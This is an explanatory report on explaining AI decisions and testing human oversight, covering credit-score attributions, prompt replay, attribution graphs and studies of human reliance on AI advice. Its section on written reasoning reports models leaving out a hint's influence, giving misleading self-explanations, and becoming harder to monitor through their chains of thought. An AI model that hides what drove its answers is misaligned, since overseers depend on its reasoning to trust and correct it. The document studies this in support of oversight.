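The log entry cannot show whether the applicant's low score came from her income, her missed payment or both, because it is consistent with all three explanations. To find out, someone has to change one of these facts and run the model again.

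The log also has entries for people with different incomes, but those people differ from her in other ways too. If people on low incomes also miss more payments, an analyst who compares thousands of entries may mistake an effect of missed payments for an effect of income. Rerunning the model with only her income changed avoids this problem.

The main methods of explanation vary different things and need different records:

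| Method | Question | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley attribution | How far did each fact move the score from a typical one? | The saved input, a working copy of the model, data on other cases |
| Counterfactual explanation | What change would have led to a different outcome? | The saved input, a working copy of the model, the threshold |
| Prompt replay | Did this part of the prompt affect the answer? | The full prompt, the settings, the same model version |
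| Training-data attribution | Which training examples made this output more likely? | The training data and the model's weights |
| Attribution graph | Which internal steps led to the next token? | The exact text up to that token and the model's weights |
| Written reasoning | What did the model write before it answered? | The reasoning text, if anyone saved it |

Written reasoning is the only one of these explanations that people can get without varying anything. To check whether it is faithful, a reader has to use one of the other methods.

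### Two explanations of one refusal

The bank uses the model in the first row. For this applicant, the model gives −2.0 + 0.05 × 42 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.5, which converts to a score of 0.38.

*Shapley attribution* comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the facts about the applicant. The calculation starts from a typical case, say the population means of 50 for income and 0.2 for missed payments. The log-odds for that case are −2.0 + 2.5 − 0.12 = 0.38. (This happens to have the same digits as the applicant's score, but log-odds of 0.38 convert to a score of 0.59.) The analyst then replaces each mean with the applicant's own figure, one at a time, and notes how much the result changes. Since the order of the replacements can matter, she averages over all possible orders:

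*φⱼ* = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* and *j*) − *v*(*P*)]

Here *φⱼ* is the contribution of fact *j*, *n* is the number of facts, and the sum covers every order. *P* stands for the facts that she replaced before *j*, and *v* is the model's result after the replacements in brackets. The bank's model simply adds its terms together, so every order gives the same contributions:

- **Income:** 0.05 × (42 − 50) = −0.40
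- **Missed payments:** −0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = −0.48

The contributions account for the whole difference between the typical case and hers, since 0.38 − 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.50.

A *counterfactual explanation* starts from the threshold instead. The threshold score of 0.45 corresponds to log-odds of about −0.20, so the applicant was short by 0.30. She would have been approved with an income of 48,000 euros, since the extra 6,000 would have added 6 × 0.05 = 0.30, or with no missed payment, which would have added 0.60.

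Both explanations are correct, but they have different uses. The applicant can act on the counterfactuals by looking for a better-paid job or, if she did not miss the payment, by having the record corrected. The Shapley contributions are a poor guide for her because they make the missed payment look like the bigger obstacle, although a higher income alone would have been enough. They also compare her with someone who missed 0.2 payments, which is impossible. The contributions are more useful to a risk manager, who can add them up across thousands of refusals. The totals show whether income or missed payments account for most of the shortfall and whether this differs between groups of customers, which the counterfactuals would not show.

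Shapley contributions depend heavily on the comparison group. If the bank compares the applicant with approved customers, with perhaps a mean income of 60 and an average of 0.1 missed payments, income contributes −0.90 and missed payments −0.54. Income becomes the main reason for the low score. If the bank compares her with a group whose mean income is 40, her income raises her score slightly. Neither the application nor the model has changed, so a bank that reports contributions should always name the comparison group.

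A larger model might use twenty facts, which can be combined in more than a million ways, so software usually estimates each fact's contribution from a sample of those combinations. Replacing facts one at a time can also produce profiles of people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and there is little reason to care how the model would score them.

The company chooses which counterfactuals to report, a weakness that also appeared in case C-203/22. Counterfactuals are also easy to mistake for promises. At an income of 48, the applicant would score 0.4502, which barely passes. If she returns a year later with that income and the bank has raised its threshold to 0.46, it will refuse her again. The bank should say which version of the model the counterfactual describes and whether it will honour the result.

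### Replaying a prompt with one change

Nobody can write out a language model as a short equation, but an engineer can still change its input and observe how the output changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assesses two patients for heart disease. Their profiles differ only in age, and the model gives different answers, so age must have made the difference.

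The bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage could do the same with its logged prompt. If an engineer suspects that a brochure the system retrieved and added to the prompt led to the recommendation, she can run the prompt with and without the brochure, keeping everything else the same.

Outputs vary, so the engineer needs to run each version many times. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a single run is not definitive evidence. Suppose the chatbot recommends the mortgage in 90 of 100 runs with the brochure and in 40 of 100 without it. The brochure clearly affects the recommendation, but if she had run each version only once, she would have had a 42% chance of getting the same result from both (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). She might then have wrongly concluded that the brochure had no effect.

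Choosing what to change is harder than running the test. Changing one thing at a time misses combinations, such as a brochure that affects the answer only when the customer mentions retirement. Random edits can produce text that no customer would write. Mayne and colleagues found that one earlier method, applied to breast cancer records, generated patients with medically inconsistent details. For their own tests, they used pairs of real records that differed in at most two facts.

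An engineer can also ask the model what edit to the input would have changed its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) counts such an explanation as faithful if the suggested edit flips the model's prediction. It also measures how close the edited text is to the original, because a model could flip almost any decision by rewriting the whole text. This is one of the few kinds of explanation that a user can check without access to the model's internals.

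### Tracing an output to training data

If the chatbot still recommends the mortgage when nothing in the prompt favours it, the cause may lie in its training. The direct test is to retrain the model without a suspect document and compare the results. A bank can retrain a small credit model in seconds, but retraining a large language model is too expensive, so researchers estimate the result instead.

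One way of doing so uses *influence functions*, which come from statistics. They estimate how much the model's error on an output *x* would change if its developers had left out the training example *z*:

change in error ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples. The *gradient* ∇*L*(*z*) lists how the error on *z* responds to a small change in each weight, and ∇*L*(*x*) does the same for the output *x*. The matrix *H* describes how the gradients change as the weights change. A large positive result means training on *z* moved the weights in a direction that also made *x* more likely. But *H* has one entry for every pair of weights, or 4.9 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 70 billion weights, so any practical method has to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training continued until no small change to the weights would reduce the error, but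 developers of large models usually stop earlier.

The method ranks training documents by their estimated influence. The ranking can mislead when many documents contain the same information. If a thousand web pages name Austin as the capital of Texas, the model would still have learned this if any one of them had been missing. Each page therefore has almost no influence, although together the pages fully account for the answer.

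Searching the training data for text that resembles the output takes much less computation. A match is strong evidence of the output's source if the model has reproduced a long, unusual passage word for word, but weak evidence for an ordinary sentence, because the model could have learned the same thing from many other places.

All of this requires the training data, with provenance records that identify each document. Usually only the developer has them, since companies disclose little about their training data. If a bank buys a model and trains it further on its own customer-service transcripts, it can search those transcripts but not the data the model was trained on before.

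### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of some of the steps inside a model that led to a particular token. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a series of them in March 2025. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in roughly this way:

1. They trained a more readable *replacement model* to imitate parts of the original. A single artificial neuron typically responds to several unrelated things, so they substituted 30 million *features*, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas.
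2. They ran a prompt and added *error nodes* for whatever the replacement model failed to reproduce. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their size shows how much is missing.
3. They calculated how strongly the active features affected one another and the next token, and removed the weak connections.
4. They grouped related features by hand and labelled the groups.
5. They altered those features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

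In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which the model used alongside the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

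The swap is the most convincing part because it tests the original model, while the graph describes the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses about the original and consider changes in its output the most important test.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Researchers can choose prompts that work well, but an investigator has to explain the model's response to the prompt that caused the harm. Each graph also covers only one output token, so if a chatbot's bad advice runs to 500 tokens, the investigator must decide which of them to explain.

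Later work has removed some of the limitations. The original graphs took the model's attention as given, so they could not show why the model used one earlier word rather than another. Anthropic has since extended its method to attention. The OpenMOSS group built replacement models that also cover attention, and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, can draw the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model.

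Labelling the features by hand takes a lot of time. *ADAG* (2026) describes software that groups them and writes the descriptions automatically. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives much of the same work to a language model, which produced useful annotations in a test on 15 reference graphs from a single model. The language model did not use information about where in the prompt each feature was active, which human analysts would look at. Automatic labelling saves effort, but each label is itself an explanation and may be wrong.

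*ADAG*'s experiments used the model's own neurons instead of substitute features. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks this is the right approach in general. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters, and that researchers misread the early evidence to the contrary. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, investigators could study the original model directly, without wondering what the substitute features had missed.

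A simpler approach is to list the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation, without working out how they connect. Anthropic's *Jacobian lens* does this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses, but they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

Two of the leading teams have scaled back their aim of explaining models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in December 2025, that they had turned from reverse-engineering models to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. It now gives more of its time to immediate safety work, including investigations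 into why a model misbehaved in a particular incident. Such investigations are closer to what an organisation needs when it has a log and a complaint, but they still require specialists with access to the model's weights.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. For most organisations this is the easiest explanation to obtain, since they only have to save it. But the reasoning may leave out some of what affected the answer.

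In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was also longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so longer reasoning is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

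Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, which was always wrong. According to the main judge, another language model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

Young also used a second measure, which searched for telltale words and referred unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The two sometimes disagreed widely:

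| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the main judge | Acknowledged, according to the second measure |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

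Most of the disagreement probably arises because the measures count different things. The word search counts any mention of the professor, while the main judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on her opinion. A model can write that a professor favours B and that it will work the problem out independently, then answer B. A mention alone therefore shows little, so anyone reading such reasoning in a log should check which consideration it presents as decisive.

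DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost double its earlier figure. This is weak evidence of improvement, because Young's hints were more explicit, the main judge defined acknowledgment more broadly, and the model may have changed. Young also ran each version of a question only once. Some models may have switched answers by chance, which would leave them with nothing to acknowledge, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

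In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgment, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but it may just be brevity, since people answering multiple-choice questions rarely list their influences. Either way, an organisation that logs only the answers loses most of this evidence.

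Mayne and colleagues take a different approach and ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model. They showed five other language models a question and the first model's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a slightly different question, with and without its explanation. Their measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

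For example, if the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the result is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the results ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The conclusion was the same when the models' chains of thought replaced the explanations they gave to users.

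This is good evidence that explanations carry information, but most of that information seems not to be specific to the model explaining itself. When the researchers instead used an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the predictors still got roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The explanations apparently helped mostly by showing what any competent reasoner would consider relevant to the case. The remaining tenth of the benefit, which appeared in every family of models, suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

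Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. That sounded reasonable, but a single replay with the men and women swapped showed that the model was not following this principle, because it steered.

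More recent work suggests that written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, though it calls its measures imperfect. Lindsey is concerned that more of a model's thinking now happens internally rather than in the text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of leading models before release, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. Results from 2025 may therefore be too favourable for the newest models.

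Researchers disagree about whether a model's chain of thought (CoT) explains its behaviour. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating it as an explanation of how a model works, and estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using CoT treat it that way. Among medical papers the share was 38%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that part of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since a text can leave out one influence and still report others accurately. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by the evaluation organisation METR, suggests regarding the chain of thought as a scratchpad. On this view, the text is most useful where a model needs it to remember or plan something.

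METR's suggestion fits the hint experiments well. A model can copy an answer from a hint without a scratchpad, so it can easily leave the hint's influence out of its text. When it needs the scratchpad, as it may for a long calculation, an investigator can learn a good deal from what it writes. She should be most cautious about influences that need no working out, such as a customer's name or a professor's opinion. To check for these, she can replay the prompt or ask a specialist to compare the text with the model's internal steps, as *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does with attribution graphs.

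### The dispute over after-the-fact explanation

The philosopher Boris Babic doubts that explanations constructed after a decision contribute to understanding at all. In his example, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary of his 2022 panel, a judge denies a prisoner parole, and the court clerk explains that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. The explanation fits the facts, but so would many others, and nothing connects it to the judge's reasons.

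Babic makes the same complaint about LIME, a widely used method that explains a complex model's output by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour on similar inputs. He argues that the formula is a poor guide to what the model will do next, because it is only one of many possible rationales and can change when new data arrive. Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist on the same panel, compared such partial views to photographs of a mountain, where a small enough patch may look flat.

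A variation on the bank's model shows how this can hurt an applicant. Suppose income above 45 no longer raises the score. A formula fitted to incomes between 40 and 44 would add 0.05 for each additional thousand euros and predict approval at 48. In fact, the applicant's score would stop at 0.41 however much she earned. A formula fitted evenly to incomes from 30 to 60 would give half that slope, which is too low below 45 and too high above it. The applicant sees only the result, not the range the analyst chose.

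Defenders of approximate explanations judge them by whether they predict a model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues hold that people mainly want to know how a model behaves on inputs similar to a given one, and that an explanation is faithful to the extent that it helps them predict this. METR similarly argues that complete faithfulness is a very demanding standard, which most safety analyses may not require. On this view, several explanations can be acceptable as long as each makes correct predictions, as with the applicant's two counterfactuals, which are different but both true.

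The orange shirt example is a fair criticism of explanations that someone has only fitted to the record, but a much weaker criticism of explanations that someone has tested. Nobody can bring the same prisoner back in a blue shirt and ask the judge to decide again, but an engineer can change one input and run the model again. She could also discover the limit at 45 by running the application with an income of 48 before telling the applicant that 48 would be enough. An approximate explanation can therefore be informative if somebody has checked it against the real model over the range where its reader will rely on it.

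This makes such explanations safer for engineers than for customers, who cannot rerun anything. *Explainability won't save AI*, written for Brookings by Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations. Most of them used explanation methods internally, to check their models and find spurious correlations. They had trouble offering explanations to users, partly because of privacy risks and the difficulty of producing good enough information in real time.

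Babic also objects that these explanations are of little help with legal or moral questions, and testing does not resolve that objection. The applicant may accept that one missed payment counted against her as much as €12,000 of extra income would have counted in her favour (0.6 / 0.05 = 12) and still ask why it should count that much. Only the people who chose the data and approved the model can answer that, and they need evidence about how often customers with a missed payment fail to repay.

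Newman adds that for some high-stakes decisions it may be better to forgo deep learning, which would also remove the need for these methods. Doshi-Velez says that developers sometimes choose opaque models for convenience, although in fields such as image recognition the added complexity can improve accuracy. A bank that can predict repayment about as well with a short formula has little reason to use anything else. It can show its staff the formula itself, so the only approximation left is in how the formula represents the customer.

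## Measuring whether people understand

A bank can show its staff the exact formula behind a credit score, and some of them may still be unable to use it. To find out who can, the bank has to set them a task and mark the results. The common tests capture different abilities:

| Test | What the person does | Ability it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the system's output on a new input | Predicting |
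| Counterfactual prediction | Sees an input and its output, then predicts the output after a change to the input | Saying what would change the output |
| Finding planted errors | Checks outputs, some of which the examiner knows to be wrong | Acting, as far as noticing errors |
| Appropriate reliance | Makes decisions with advice that is sometimes wrong | Acting, including the final decision |
| Self-rating | States how well she understands the system | None (it captures confidence) |

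People's ability to explain a system's behaviour needs a separate test. Their explanations are easy to mark for the bank's formula but hard to mark for a language model, because nobody has a full account of how the model works to check them against.

The bank's model approves applicants who score at least 0.45. An applicant with an income of €50,000 and two missed payments scores 0.33, so an employee passes the forward simulation test by predicting a refusal. If one of the missed payments was a clerical mistake, correcting it raises the score to 0.48, so she passes the counterfactual test by predicting an approval.

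Planted errors must have a known right answer. Ordinary refusals are unsuitable because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. But the examiner can take an applicant who earns €60,000 a year and has missed no payments, and enter her monthly income of €5,000 in place of her annual income. Her score drops from 0.73 to 0.15, and an attentive employee should notice why.

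People can score well on a simulation test without understanding the system. If a system is right 80% of the time, someone who knows the task perfectly but nothing about the system will predict 80% of its outputs by always giving the right answer. The examiner can prevent this by choosing cases so that the system is right in only half of them. *Counterfactual* tests differ in what people see beforehand. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the person studies the original input, the output and the explanation before predicting the output for a changed input.

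### Catching errors and raising false alarms

An overseer can catch every planted error by rejecting everything, so the share of errors she catches is not enough to judge her by. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, which separates an overseer's *sensitivity* (how well she can detect errors) from her *response bias* (how readily she reports an error on given evidence). The standard measure of sensitivity is

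*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they flag. The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Someone who flags outputs at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their *d′* is zero.

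Suppose two planners, Ana and Ben, each check the same 100 crew rosters, of which 20 are bad:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rosters flagged | 13 of 20 (65%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Good rosters flagged | 8 of 80 (10%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| *d′* | 0.39 + 1.28 = 1.67 | 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 |
| Right decisions | 85 | 66 |

Ben catches more bad rosters than Ana because he flags more rosters of both kinds. He is no better at telling good from bad. If he flagged only 10% of the good rosters, as Ana does, he would catch about 60% of the bad ones.

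Ben may be the better overseer, even though he makes fewer right decisions than the 80 someone would get by approving every roster. If publishing a bad roster does more than about five times as much harm as needlessly rechecking a good one, Ben's two misses and 32 false alarms do the airline less harm than Ana's seven misses and eight false alarms.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule for how much evidence a checker should require:

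*β\** = (share correct / share wrong) × (*V*_CR + *C*_FA) / (*V*_H + *C*_M)

Here *V*_CR is the value of leaving a correct output alone, *C*_FA the cost of a false alarm, *V*_H the value of catching an error and *C*_M the cost of missing one. The checker should flag an output only when the evidence is at least *β\** times as likely with a wrong output as with a correct one. There are four good rosters for every bad one, so if the stakes are equal, *β\** is 4, and a planner should flag a roster only when what she sees is at least four times as likely in a bad roster as in a good one. If the stakes are four times as high for bad rosters, *β\** falls to 1.

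A manager can change how readily Ben flags rosters by telling him how serious each kind of mistake is, but raising his *d′* requires better information, more knowledge of rosters or more time. Benk (2026) points out that accuracy can hide a change in the threshold. An analyst who starts confirming suspects on less evidence puts more innocent people at risk of accusation, even if her overall accuracy stays high.

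Small tests give imprecise results. Even with 100 rosters, the standard error of Ana's *d′* is about 0.35, so the gap of 0.14 between her and Ben could easily be chance. If a planner finds all five errors in a short test, her hit rate is 100% and *z* is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which turns five out of five into 5.5 / 6, or 92%. Reliable tests therefore need many cases and some expertise. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect that regulators will have to balance such tests against cheap checklists.

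The examiner also has to decide what counts as an error. This is simple for an illegal rest period, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker want overseers to detect unfair outputs too, which requires the examiner to choose a standard of fairness first. Flagging a loan decision as unfair can be a hit under one standard and a false alarm under another.

Detecting an error does not ensure a good decision, because the overseer may replace a wrong answer with another wrong one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks error detection below *synergy*, where people and the system do better together than either would alone.

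### Predicting a model without correcting it

Many of the best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used systems much simpler than today's. They are still worth knowing because they compared several of these abilities under controlled conditions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 online workers estimated the selling prices of apartments in New York City. About a fifth worked alone, and the rest had help from a price formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people either could or couldn't see the numbers inside it. All versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

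Participants guessed the formula's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-fact formula were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with an eight-fact formula they could not see followed theirs, although following them more closely would have made their estimates for ordinary apartments more accurate.

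The last apartment contained the planted error. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet (67 square metres). The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and produced a price of $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who were shown the formula could see why, yet their estimates stayed closer to the wrong price than those of people who were not shown it. Those who saw the two-fact formula estimated $1.48 million on average. A second experiment with 750 people, which used prices typical of the whole United States, gave much the same results.

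Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In their third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before seeing the formula, and those who then saw its numbers did no worse on the unusual apartments than those who did not. In the fourth, some people received a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Visible numbers again made people worse at correcting the error, but only when they had not received the message. Overload is therefore a plausible cause, though the experiments did not measure what people attended to.

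An organisation cannot use a high score in forward simulation as a substitute for a test with planted errors. The people with the two-fact formula could predict its mistake, yet they made the same mistake themselves.

### Which explanations improve prediction

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared five kinds of explanation using forward and counterfactual tests. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and some took part twice. One task used a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

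In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. Only the explanations were new, so any improvement probably came from them. The examples with explanations were separate from the test cases because an explanation can reveal the answer. LIME, for example, displays the output it predicts.

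Two results stood out:

- **LIME**, the formula-fitting method, improved accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points across both kinds of test, from an average of about 71% without explanations.
- **Prototypes**, which show the most similar known case, improved counterfactual predictions by nearly 10 points across both tasks, from an average of about 63%.

The remaining results were inconclusive. Most had margins of error of around 10 points, so a useful effect could have gone unnoticed. The two successes are also uncertain, because Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, and at the usual significance threshold one would, on average, look like a success even if no explanation worked.

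An explanation can be accurate and still not help. In one example, a method called Anchor reported that the word "bittersweet" had led the model to judge a review positive. The explanation covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave students no guidance on the counterfactual version, which used "teary" instead. A bank employee would face the same problem if she learned that an applicant's high income had secured a loan and then had to predict what would happen if that income fell. She would also need to know how far the income could fall before the decision changed.

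### Accepting advice that is right or wrong

By 2020, many studies had reported that people make better decisions when a system explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the systems in these studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the system's help, while the system alone reached 87%. In such a study, anything that makes people accept more advice will improve their results, even if they understand none of it.

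Bansal and colleagues selected cases on which an AI system was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged beer or book reviews, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the system's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a written argument.

In every condition, people with advice did better than either people or the system alone. But explanations did not help significantly more than showing the system's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In terms of the roster example, explanations made people flag less, as Ana does compared with Ben, without evidently improving their ability to tell whether the system was right.

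In a pilot study with 50 people per condition, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers reduced this problem somewhat. If only the positive opening of a beer review was highlighted, a reader could easily overlook its negative ending. But people who saw evidence for both answers did worse overall than those who saw evidence for one.

One way to make people examine an explanation is to change when they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong. One group had no advice, and two received it immediately with an explanation, one of them also with a warning when the AI was uncertain. The other three groups used *cognitive forcing*, meaning a design that interrupts quick,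 habitual decisions:

- They could see the advice only by clicking a button.
- They had to decide first, then saw the advice and could change their minds.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the advice.

Together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with immediate explanations, though people still accepted some wrong advice on meals they would have judged better alone. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. An organisation that relies on such a design should therefore check each overseer's results as well as the average.

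Having people decide first also makes reliance easier to measure. *Weight of advice*, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used in their third experiment, is the distance someone moves divided by the distance between her first answer and the advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

If a planner initially wants 10 reserve pilots, the software recommends 20 and she settles on 15, she has moved 5 of the 10 pilots towards the recommendation, so the weight she gave the advice is 5 / 10, or 0.5. This figure does not show whether she was right to change her number. To measure appropriate reliance, the examiner has to calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice and check whether she gives the good advice more weight.

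### Where explanations helped

Explanations reduce overreliance in some conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI across five studies. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they gain from it. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, where people could find the exit without much help. In hard mazes, explanations reduced overreliance because checking whether a marked route hits a wall takes much less work than finding a route. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to check and when rewards for correct answers were higher.

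Mazes are unusually well suited to explanations because a person can verify the whole route by looking at it. Some professional tasks are similar. An auditor can open the passage that a system cites, and a planner told that a roster breaks a rest rule can count the hours. By contrast, a bank employee who sees that income lowered a score by 0.40 can check the arithmetic but not whether the applicant will repay.

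What the person already knows also matters. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, discuss an earlier experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with a system that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

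People who were good at identifying birds could apparently tell when to trust the system, while people who could barely recognise a fake review could not, and they made the system's results worse. This agrees with the theoretical result that an explanation of a system does not reveal its errors to someone who knows nothing about the task, although this was not a test of explanations in particular.

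The experiments that found harm also found benefits. The two-fact formula made the price model easier to predict, which is useful to someone who needs to predict it. LIME and prototypes each helped with one kind of problem. Buçinca and colleagues gave all three forcing groups the same explanations as the group that saw them immediately, so an explanation that fails on its own may work as part of a better procedure.

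### The pooled evidence

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on its task, so researchers also combine experiments in *meta-analyses*. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Combinations did worse on decisions between fixed options than on creative tasks such as writing.

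Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on these features and more on how people and AI divide the work. That advice is reasonable given the average effects, but an average near zero can hide opposite effects, which Bansal and colleagues found within one set of experiments. The results also varied enormously between studies, and there were too few studies to test whether explanations work with some kinds of AI and not with others.

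The most recent meta-analysis is much larger. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 edition covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Overall, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

The finding on explanations is different. Where the AI gave an explanation, people improved more over working alone (*p* = 0.002). This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of understanding than it may seem, for several reasons:

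- The comparison is with people working alone. If the AI is better than they are, an explanation that persuades them to accept everything will also improve their results.
- The paper reports no corresponding benefit when the standard is the better of person and AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow that comparison.
- Studies with explanations may differ from the others in further ways, such as the task or the people.
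- The analysis tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so some may appear to matter by chance.

Having people and AI handle different parts of a task was associated with better results on both comparisons. The 2026 paper also treats this as something to test in new experiments.

Analysing advice as a detection task helps explain why one rule does not fit all of these studies. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows that leaning towards accepting an AI's advice helps people when the AI is more accurate than they are, but can hurt them when it is less accurate. An explanation that makes people more likely to accept advice can therefore help in one study and harm in another, without changing what anyone understands.

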